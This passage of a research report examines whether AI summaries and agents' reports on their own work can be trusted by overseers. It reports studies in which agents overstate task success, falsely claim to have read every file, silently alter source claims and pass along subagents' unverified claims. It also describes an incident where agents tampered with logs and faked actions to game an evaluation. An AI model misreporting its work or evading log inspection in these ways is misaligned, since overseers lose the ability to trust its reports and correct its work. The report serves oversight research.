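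With written reasoning, Claude became much less faithful to both kinds of document, so its gap barely changed, at 32.1 points. It faithfully reported only 10.3% of opposing claims and 42.4% of confirming ones. It often described the documents as fabricated or as parody. The documents were fabricated, so this suspicion was reasonable, even though the task was only to summarize.

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning may not find a warning that the summary is unfaithful. When GPT-4o's reasoning led to an unfaithful summary, the model most often discussed the document's structure or style and never mentioned changing the claim. Claude usually argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, which at least shows the overseer that it disagreed with the source.

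A direct instruction to report only what the document states, without adding opinion, helped most of the 15 models that received it. Faithfulness to opposing documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude. The score fell for four models. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim and added a disclaimer, which the study counts as faithful. The instruction stopped it from adding disclaimers, and its score dropped from 86.7% to 80.1%. Overseers may get better results by asking for a faithful summary and a separate note of any disagreement, although the study didn't test that wording.

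Asking for a quotation doesn't fully solve the problem either. When the researchers asked models to quote the document's conclusion, most of the open-weight models had small gaps, but Claude's gap was 45.4 points. Overseers can at least check quotations automatically by searching the original record for the exact words.

### What the gap means for an overseer

The opposing claims are mostly false or offensive, and a public assistant may be right not to repeat them without comment. Zahraei and colleagues accept that a model should intervene when someone asks for advice, such as whether to drink bleach. But an overseer reading records needs to know what they contain, and an archive of safety research is likely to include hateful text from tests, dangerous instructions and agents' mistakes.

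Suppose an agent miscalculates a failure rate and later agents rely on the wrong figure. A summarizer that silently corrects the figure hides both the mistake and the need to recheck the later work. On opposing documents about facts and mathematics, GPT-4o silently reversed or replaced the claim 6.5% of the time. Claude added a visible correction when summarizing 23.4% of these documents. The study counts these corrections as unfaithful, but an overseer would want them, provided the summary also gives the original claim.

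Refusals count against a model too, even though an overseer who gets a refusal knows to open the record. On opposing documents about safety topics, three models with large gaps failed in very different ways:

| Model | Faithful | Refused | Silently reversed | Changed in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B after preference training | 36.3% | 0% | 46.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 23.9% |
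| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 46.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% |

Claude was less faithful than GPT-4o by the study's measure, but its summaries would mislead an overseer less often. The overseer would have to spend time reading the records Claude refused to summarize.

The study's definition of hedging is also strict, and includes phrases such as "according to the document" that many overseers would welcome. This matters most for a further test on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Seven models were unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, mainly because they hedged, but writing that an anonymous poster "claims" something is arguably more accurate. Only two of the 4,592 responses contained silent reversals, and written reasoning made all seven models more faithful. The high reversal rates on the artificial documents may therefore depend on their confident, official style,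 which agents' research records could well share.

A language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, labelled all the outputs. The researchers checked its labels on 100 outputs against those of five human annotators, and most of the annotators agreed with its verdict of faithful or unfaithful every time. That is reassuring, but the sample was small and its outputs all came from one model.

A bigger limitation is the age of the models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, is well behind the best models available at the end of that year. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in part of the study but excluded them because their outputs were empty or unusable. The trend with size is a reason to test newer models, but it doesn't establish how they would behave.

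### Changes in tone and emphasis

A summary can keep to the facts and still change the tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured this in summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. They had GPT-4o-mini classify each source as positive, negative or neutral, and then classify its summary in the same way. With n sources, the rate of framing changes is:

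φ = (1/n) Σ 1[source's class ≠ summary's class]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so φ is the share of summaries that changed class.

They also measured whether summaries gave too much weight to the opening of the source. They split each source into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each third, using numerical representations of the texts' meaning. If b is the similarity to the beginning and m the similarity to the middle, the share of summaries that overweight the opening is:

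ψ = (1/n) Σ 1[b > m + 0.05]

Averaged over four models and both datasets, 21.86% of summaries changed the source's framing between positive, neutral and negative, and 5.94% gave too much weight to its opening. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini, all small or old by late 2026. The rate of framing changes ranged from 14.5% for the larger Llama model to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, both on reviews. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. For any model and dataset, at most 2.2% of summaries went from negative to positive, and at most 1.8% went from positive to negative.

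These rates probably overstate the harm. In one example, a customer likes several things about a tablet, lists its faults and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but a shopper might find the summary fair. Some apparent changes may also be classification errors. Alessa and colleagues had no human summaries for comparison and didn't test whether the changes affected anyone's decisions. The measure of emphasis has a similar weakness, because the opening of an interview may deserve extra weight if it introduces the topic.

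None of the 18 remedies they tried solved every problem, and some that helped with one made another worse. When the larger Llama model summarized reviews, making negative words less likely reduced framing changes from 14.5% to 13.6% but raised overweighted openings from 7.0% to 18.4%. Summarizing each third of the text separately made the summaries more similar to their sources on average but raised overweighted openings to 15.1%. A prompt that warned the same model against bias reduced framing changes in interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%. Both reductions in framing changes amount to nine summaries in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

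The clearest improvement came in a separate fact-checking task, where the researchers asked models to say how confident they were. Phi-3-mini judged pairs of news items, each made up of a true item and a false version of it. On older news, the request raised the share of pairs in which it got both right from 12% to 31%. The same request lowered the larger Llama model's score from 26% to 18%.

### What summaries leave out

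Someone has to decide what belonged in a summary before its omissions can be counted. Medicine has made progress on this because hospitals already use AI to summarize patients' records, and clinicians can judge what matters. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written summaries and found 46 omissions but only five hallucinations, meaning statements that the record didn't support.

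OmitEHR is a tool for finding omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital notes. To build it, Lin and colleagues collected the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, about 580 sentences per admission, and the clinician-written summary of each. GPT-5-mini labelled which sentences in the notes were reflected in the clinician's summary. They then trained a smaller model to predict those labels from the notes alone. For a new admission, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and any sentences missing from the summary are possible omissions.

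The researchers tested OmitEHR on Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 admissions. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each summary. An average of 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as clinically meaningful by at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini ranked the sentences instead. Running OmitEHR cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

The 46 omissions in the earlier evaluation come to about 0.3 per summary, so the clinicians using OmitEHR confirmed roughly 18 times as many per summary. The two studies used different summaries and methods, but one likely reason for the difference is that people find more omissions when given a list of candidates to check. The 5.6 figure could be too low, because the clinicians reviewed only ten candidates per summary. It could also be too high, because one clinician's agreement was enough and each candidate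 came with an AI-written explanation. Clinicians leave things out too, and the study didn't review clinician-written summaries in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model.

An overseer of an AI research archive would struggle to copy this method. OmitEHR learned from thousands of human-written summaries, and few research archives have anything comparable. It learned what people usually include, so a similar tool might give a low rank to a problem that nobody had reported before, such as the 12 test runs in which a model switched off its monitoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked what its own summaries covered, so an overseer who doesn't trust the summarizer would need a different model for the check.

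Recent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI suggest that the best current models still have trouble judging what matters. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the successors of those two, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

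These weren't tests of summarization, and one organisation's tasks may not be typical. But an overseer with 10,000 records needs a summarizer that can pick out the key findings. Telling a model to be faithful won't help if it fails to identify those 12 runs as important. A model that overrates its own output is also a poor choice for summarizing an archive it helped write.

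## Do AI agents report accurately on their own work?

AI agents often overstate what they have done. On long, tedious tasks, they frequently skip part of the work and then either claim to have finished it or don't mention the gap. In everyday programming, more than a third but fewer than half of their work reports contain at least one claim that researchers could show to be unfaithful.

An AI agent's report on its own work is easier to check than most summaries, because the software that runs the agent usually logs every file the agent opens and every command it runs.

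### Agents that claim to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, five review tasks that test agents' claims about how much they reviewed, such as "I read all 240 files". In each task, an agent had to examine a collection of files with planted defects, write a one-page brief and say how it had scoped its review.

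| Task | Material to review | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 code files | 4 | A billing service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | 100 configuration files | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check | 221 code files | 4 | A payment system checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
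| Proof review | 240 mathematical proofs | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Sprint planning | 519 documents on a software team's pending work | 3 | A nightly backup reports success while failing |

The eight proprietary models in the study could have read each of the five collections in full. Even the largest collection, the proofs, filled only 76% of the smallest model's context window, which is the amount of text it can handle at once. The researchers couldn't rule out that limited context affected the results for the study's four open-weight models.

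Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it, either by reading the file directly or through a search. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each of those 774 reports with the list of unopened files. The agent admitted that its review was incomplete in 152 runs, falsely claimed to have read everything in 409, and did neither in 213. The reports therefore misled the reader in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

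Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files in the release check, "not a sample", after leaving 46 unopened. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and it did not disclose that it had opened only 136.

Agents can also disclose what they have not checked. In one run of the proof review, Opus 5 reported reading 74 proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you", so an overseer who receives the report knows what still needs checking.

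The models differed in how often they opened everything and in how they misled:

| Model | Runs with every file opened | Incomplete reviews that misled | By a false claim | By silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75.5% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 75.6% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
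| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82.5% | 73.7% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 82.7% | 64.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85.1% | 62.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90.2% | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 94.9% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96.2% | 56.4% | 39.7% |

Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often an incomplete review misled the reader. Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 misled readers at almost the same rate, but Grok did so mostly by silence and Fable almost entirely by false claims. False claims are probably worse for an overseer, because silence at least leaves an obvious question to ask.

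These rates don't apply to every task. The researchers made the collections large and spread out the evidence for each defect, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. In other ways, the study understates the problem. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of the text, and the study counts that run as complete.

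A model judged each report, but its verdicts were at least consistent. When it judged all 774 reports eight more times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report contained a false claim or only an omission, and these don't affect the total of 80.4%.

### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that did not mention a gap in their review missed 42.0%.

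Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and only 1.8% of the time if they hadn't. False claims didn't cause the misses, but they are harmful because an overseer who believes them will think there is nothing left to check. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. Their reports were no more complete, but they did warn the overseer about the gap.

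An agent can also open the right file and still report on it inaccurately. In some runs, a model given a single file with a faulty proof restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected, much as some summarizers correct a false claim in a document without saying so.

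### Handing work to other agents

The imaginary archive of 10,000 research records might come to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The context windows in OverclaimBench ranged from 500,000 to about a million tokens, so an agent would have to review the archive in pieces. It could hand some of these to subagents, other AI agents that report back to it.

Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of using subagents in a separate experiment with 1,200 runs. They either required three Claude models and three GPT models to use subagents or prohibited them from doing so.

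| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews with an unopened file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of those reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews as a share of all 600 | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough, so fewer of them misled the reader overall. But when a review had a gap, the report was less likely to mention it, possibly because the lead agent relies on its subagents' reports. The researchers combined the logs of the lead agent and its subagents, so a lead agent that unknowingly repeated a subagent's false claim would still count as misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

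### How much of the work a report mentions

Benchmarks can exaggerate a problem by choosing hard tasks, so it helps to study ordinary work too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions include 355,942 logged actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The paper treats the agent's final message in each session as the agent's report.

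Their measure of omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

Across 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of actions, mentioning only about one in eleven.

Most of this is a matter of length. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim was matched to at most one action, so "I updated all the tests" counts as one action even if it accurately describes twenty. A report with four claims about a session with 59 actions therefore can't score below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93, even if it is honest.

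Recoverability is a measure of how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. The researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions that the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the log:

F1 = 2 × (matching actions) / (actions in the model's list + actions in the log)

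A score of 1 means the counts match exactly. The average over 5,289 sessions was 0.202, so a reader could recover roughly a fifth of the log, and only the types of action, not the particular files or commands. Short reports score low on this measure too, even when they are accurate. A correct list of four actions from a log of 59 would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

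### Which omissions are harmless

Leaving something out of a report is harmless if knowing about it wouldn't change the overseer's decision. Agents read many files to find the one they need, repeat searches and correct typing errors, and a report that listed all this would be as long as the log. But it is harmful to leave out a failed test, a requested file check that the agent skipped, or a departure from an approved plan.

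The omission measure can't distinguish these cases because it gives every action equal weight. In the SWE-chat logs, 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. A report that omits 91% of a session's actions could still mention all of these commands, while one that omits only half could leave out the one important deletion.

The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. An overseer therefore learns very little from a report's sparseness about whether the work needs fixing.

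Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether agents' reports resemble their plans more than their logs. They converted the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types, and measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in each of the other two. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three, reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log (correlation 0.55).

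The definitions guarantee part of this correlation. A report can resemble the plan more than the log only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The correlation could still mean that agents describe the work they meant to do, which would be a serious problem for an overseer who approved the plan. The result is a reason to compare reports with plans, but weak evidence that agents cover up their departures.

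### False claims in everyday reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked whether the claims in agents' reports were supported. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, took at most one report from each, and ended up with 435 usable reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log and conversation up to that point, and another verified the results. A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established.

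Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Yang and colleagues caution that this figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection, partly because some claims could not be confirmed or refuted from the records.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

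| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | After a test with a simulated program, the agent said a plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when its own file listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented one component as the cause of silent audio without having isolated it |
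| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said the live service was healthy after a fix, but the health check was for the old version |

Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one case, the agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". An overseer who asked for proof that the tests had passed would have received it, and would have caught the error only by asking whether the code had reached the right place.

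The percentages cover errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so they probably underrepresent errors that are hard to spot. A user soon finds out that a plugin doesn't start, but may never discover that an explanation was wrong. Users typically needed three more messages to deal with the problem, and the average was 4.3.

### Descriptions of submitted code

When an agent finishes a change to a shared project, it often submits a pull request, which contains the proposed code and a description for reviewers. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 406 (1.7%) had descriptions that badly mismatched the code.

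They identified these with a score that combines three simple comparisons:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests. The task-type part checks whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug. A score below 0.61 counts as a bad mismatch.

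This method finds only gross errors and misses some of them. In a sample of 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, it caught 54.8% of the bad mismatches, and 74.2% of the mismatches it flagged were genuine. It also counts partial mismatches as acceptable. If an agent wrote "fixes the crash" above a plausible change that didn't fix the crash, the method would probably still give it a high score.

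The rate varied from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 partial or complete mismatches classified by hand, the most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, but that doesn't prove that they noticed the mismatch. They may have rejected some of these submissions because the work was unfinished.

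*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 accepted pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. On four measures of similarity between the description and the code, agents scored about as well as people or slightly better. On one measure of similarity in meaning, for example, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. But a description can score well on these measures by using words and concepts related to the code, even if what it says is false. Agents also tended to make smaller changes, which are easier to describe. The comparison suggests that agents are no worse than people at describing what a change is about, but it doesn't show whether they are as truthful about what the change achieves.

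### Why 1.7%, 37% and 80% don't conflict

The three headline rates count different things, and each is a share of a different total. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides a fourth figure. It collected 6,623 failures of AI agents that users had described on Reddit, and in 10.3% of them an agent misreported its own actions. Because the total includes only reported failures, this figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work overall.

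| Rate | What the researchers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 80.4% | Reports that hid or denied a gap in coverage | 774 reviews in which the agent had left a file unopened |
| 37.24% | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim of any kind | 435 reports from everyday programming |
| 10.3% | Complaints that an agent had misreported its actions | 6,623 failures that users chose to post about |
| 1.7% | Descriptions with a very low similarity score | 23,247 pull requests |

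The 80.4% figure excludes reviews in which the agent opened every file. Of all 1,140 runs, 54.6% produced misleading reports and 35.9% produced explicit false claims. The similarity between the 35.9% and Yang and colleagues' 37.24% is a coincidence, because this study tested coverage claims on demanding tasks, while Yang and colleagues looked for any unfaithful claim in ordinary work.

The same report could count as unfaithful by Yang and colleagues' standard and as well matched by Gong and colleagues'. For example, an agent might accurately describe the code it changed, then claim, without having tested it, that the change solves the user's problem. Gong and colleagues' 1.7% is somewhat reassuring for an overseer who wants to know whether a report is about the right piece of work. Yang and colleagues' 37% is more relevant to an overseer who plans to act on every claim in the report. OverclaimBench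 is the closest guide for one who asks an agent to read a large archive.

### How training can reward a false impression

Like a misleading summary, a false work report can result from error, a slant learned in training or scheming. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show mathematically how training could produce such a slant. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training in which people choose between examples of a model's behaviour. They assume that people see only part of what the model did, such as a log, and form a belief about the rest, whereas earlier theory assumed that people could see everything.

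Let G be the true value of what an agent did, and let G_obs be the value that a person would estimate from what they can see. The overestimation error is:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Training increases the average of G_obs, which measures how good the work looks to people, because that is what their choices reveal. An agent's behaviour shows "deceptive inflation" if it has a higher average G_obs than the truly best behaviour and also a higher average E⁺, which measures how much people overrate the work. The work looks better to people because they overrate it by more.

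In the paper's example, an agent has to install software and can hide error messages from the log. If the software doesn't appear in the log, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −6, and a hidden failure −8 because it is harder to repair. If the person thinks such a log has only a 10% chance of hiding a failure, they value it at 0.1 × (−8), or −0.8.

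| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.8 |
| Tries, and shows any errors | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 1 | 4.6 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but training would teach the agent to hide them. With these numbers, the incentive to hide errors disappears only if the overseer thinks there is at least a 75% chance that a silent log means a failure. A suspicious overseer can remove that incentive, but must then treat many silent logs from successful runs as failures.

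Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which the true state completely determines what the person sees. If training produces behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the best behaviour doesn't look best, the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Overjustification means doing the task worse in order to correct a person's underestimate of the agent's work, for example by filling the log with details that the person would rather not see. Since an agent may show only overjustification, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will deceive anyone.

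The definition also leaves out anything the agent tells the person directly, so it doesn't strictly apply to work reports. The incentive to mislead is probably at least as strong in those reports, since writing "all tests pass" takes less effort than hiding an error. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's co-authors, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition deliberately assumes nothing about an agent's mental processes. An agent that learns through trial and error to leave people with a false impression counts as deceptive even if it doesn't know what they believe.

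### Carelessness, training or intent

Some of the evidence points to carelessness, because the errors don't obviously make the agents look better. In 22.0% of mismatched pull requests, the description left out significant changes, and in another case an agent miscounted 10 tasks as 14. But carelessness seems unlikely to explain why an agent that opened one proof reported reading 240.

If carelessness alone explained inaccurate reports, agents should understate their coverage about as often as they overstate it. OverclaimBench can't test this, because it automatically classed every run in which the agent opened all the files as complete, without checking whether the report understated the work.

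Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could lead agents to report unfinished work as finished. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports as well as finished work because they couldn't tell the two apart. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them, so they never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and saying they had. In the first case, graders need to see the log, while in the second, agents need harder training tasks, on which they sometimes fail and have to admit it.

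OpenAI has attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with tasks that are merely tedious.

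None of these studies tests for intent. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that they wouldn't need to judge intent, and their prompts gave agents no reason to hide anything. Evidence of intent might come from testing whether agents misreport more when they think nobody will check the log, or when a false report would serve some other aim.

An incident in 2026 shows why such a test would need a log that the agent can't alter. OpenAI's agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that agents that expected their logs to be inspected had tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of faked actions. Those agents wanted a better score, but an agent with a more dangerous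 aim could use the same methods.

### What developers say in their system cards

By 2026, developers treated false reporting as a separate problem in their system cards, the documents that describe their tests of new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

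*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes the findings in Anthropic's card from 886 sessions of internal use of Claude Mythos 5. The card describes six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, which is some evidence against scheming, but the monitoring may have missed some deception.

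In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol. These flags cover more than false reports, so the drop doesn't show that Astra's reports are twice as reliable.

The most encouraging figures come from a test in which models summarized a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card gives the rate of dishonest summaries as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

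Yet Fable 5 misled the reader in 75.5% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The two evaluations differ because a model summarizing a session with failing tests has the failures in its context, whereas an agent that skipped 59 files has to notice what it didn't do. Developers can also train a model to avoid a failure they already measure. A low rate of dishonest summaries reported in a system card is therefore not a good reason to believe an agent that says it has read the whole archive. An overseer would learn more by giving the agent a smaller archive and comparing what it says it read with the log.

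## Do readers notice when a summary has misled them?

Readers usually don't notice when a summary has misled them. In experiments with shoppers, programmers and doctors, many people accepted misleading AI output and often felt sure of their judgement. They did better when they could read the raw content or had just seen the AI fail.

### How AI summaries moved shoppers

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 278 US adults, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they first saw the seller's description. In half the conditions, they then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews. In the other half, they saw the reviews before the summary. After each step, participants used five-point scales to rate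 how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

The researchers needed positive and negative summaries that covered the same features, so they took Amazon's summary of each product and reversed its judgements by hand. In the camera's summary, for example, "fast" autofocus became "slow", and praise for the battery life became a complaint. Each product came with four real reviews, either all favourable or all unfavourable. Each participant saw two products where the summary and reviews agreed and two where they conflicted.

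Wang and colleagues measured how far each source moved a rating in its own direction:

shift = (rating after − rating before) × v

Here v is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. On average, AI summaries moved attitudes by 0.64 points and intentions to buy by 0.61 points. The average hides large differences. For a participant with an average prior rating, the researchers' model of attitudes gives:

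shift = 0.387 − 0.232v + 0.503f − 0.362vf

where f is 1 if the summary came before the reviews and 0 if it came after. Filling in the four combinations gives these shifts, in points:

| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A negative summary that came first moved attitudes about five times as far as a positive one. Part of the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. Participants had just read the seller's description, and if they already liked the product, a positive summary could raise their rating only a little.

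Summaries and reviews had about the same influence when they agreed. When they conflicted, reviews moved attitudes about 0.69 points further than summaries did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In 46% of the conflicting cases, the summary didn't change the participant's attitude, compared with 23% for the reviews.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever source they see first, forming a judgement that later information only adjusts, and that only reviews can displace an existing anchor. The second conclusion rests on weaker evidence, an exploratory analysis in which reviews were equally influential in either position but summaries lost much of their influence when they came second. A negative summary seen second still moved attitudes by 0.62 points.

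Participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness. In about two-thirds of cases, the higher-ranked source had also moved their rating more. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved their rating more, and the reverse happened in only about 5%. The researchers infer that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. But a source can be helpful without changing a rating, for instance by confirming it. If the summary and the reviews agree, whichever comes first will account for most of the shift. So 28% is probably too high an estimate of unnoticed influence.

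When asked whether they had all the information they needed, participants said yes for 89.3% of products where the summary and reviews agreed, and still said yes for 80.6% where the summary contradicted every review on the screen.

### Misleading impressions from ordinary summaries

Wang and colleagues' reversed summaries were cruder than a careful summarizer would write. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler problem with 144 people who read simulated discussion threads. Summaries that described the arguments in prose made polarised threads look balanced, and readers changed their opinions less. Showing the percentage of commenters who agreed pushed readers towards the majority view more than the comments alone did.

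An overseer could get the same false impression of balance from a sentence such as "some records support the safety case, while others raise concerns". That sentence is true whether the records are split 50–50 or 99–1. Asking for the counts would help, although an overseer who learns that 99% of records are favourable may feel pressure to agree with them.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people's views on public issues moved towards the stance of an AI summary, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the search results page than in the middle. Position made no such difference to what they intended to do or which policies they supported. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes an experiment in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions even when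 the summaries were accurate.

Summaries also influence what people write afterward. In two experiments with simulated social media, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* found that users who saw an AI summary wrote better comments, but engaged less with the thread and stayed closer to the summary's meaning in what they wrote. An overseer's follow-up questions could narrow in the same way. An overseer who reads that "monitoring stayed on throughout 99.4%" of test runs may ask about the other 0.6% but not about how the agents grouped the runs.

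### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

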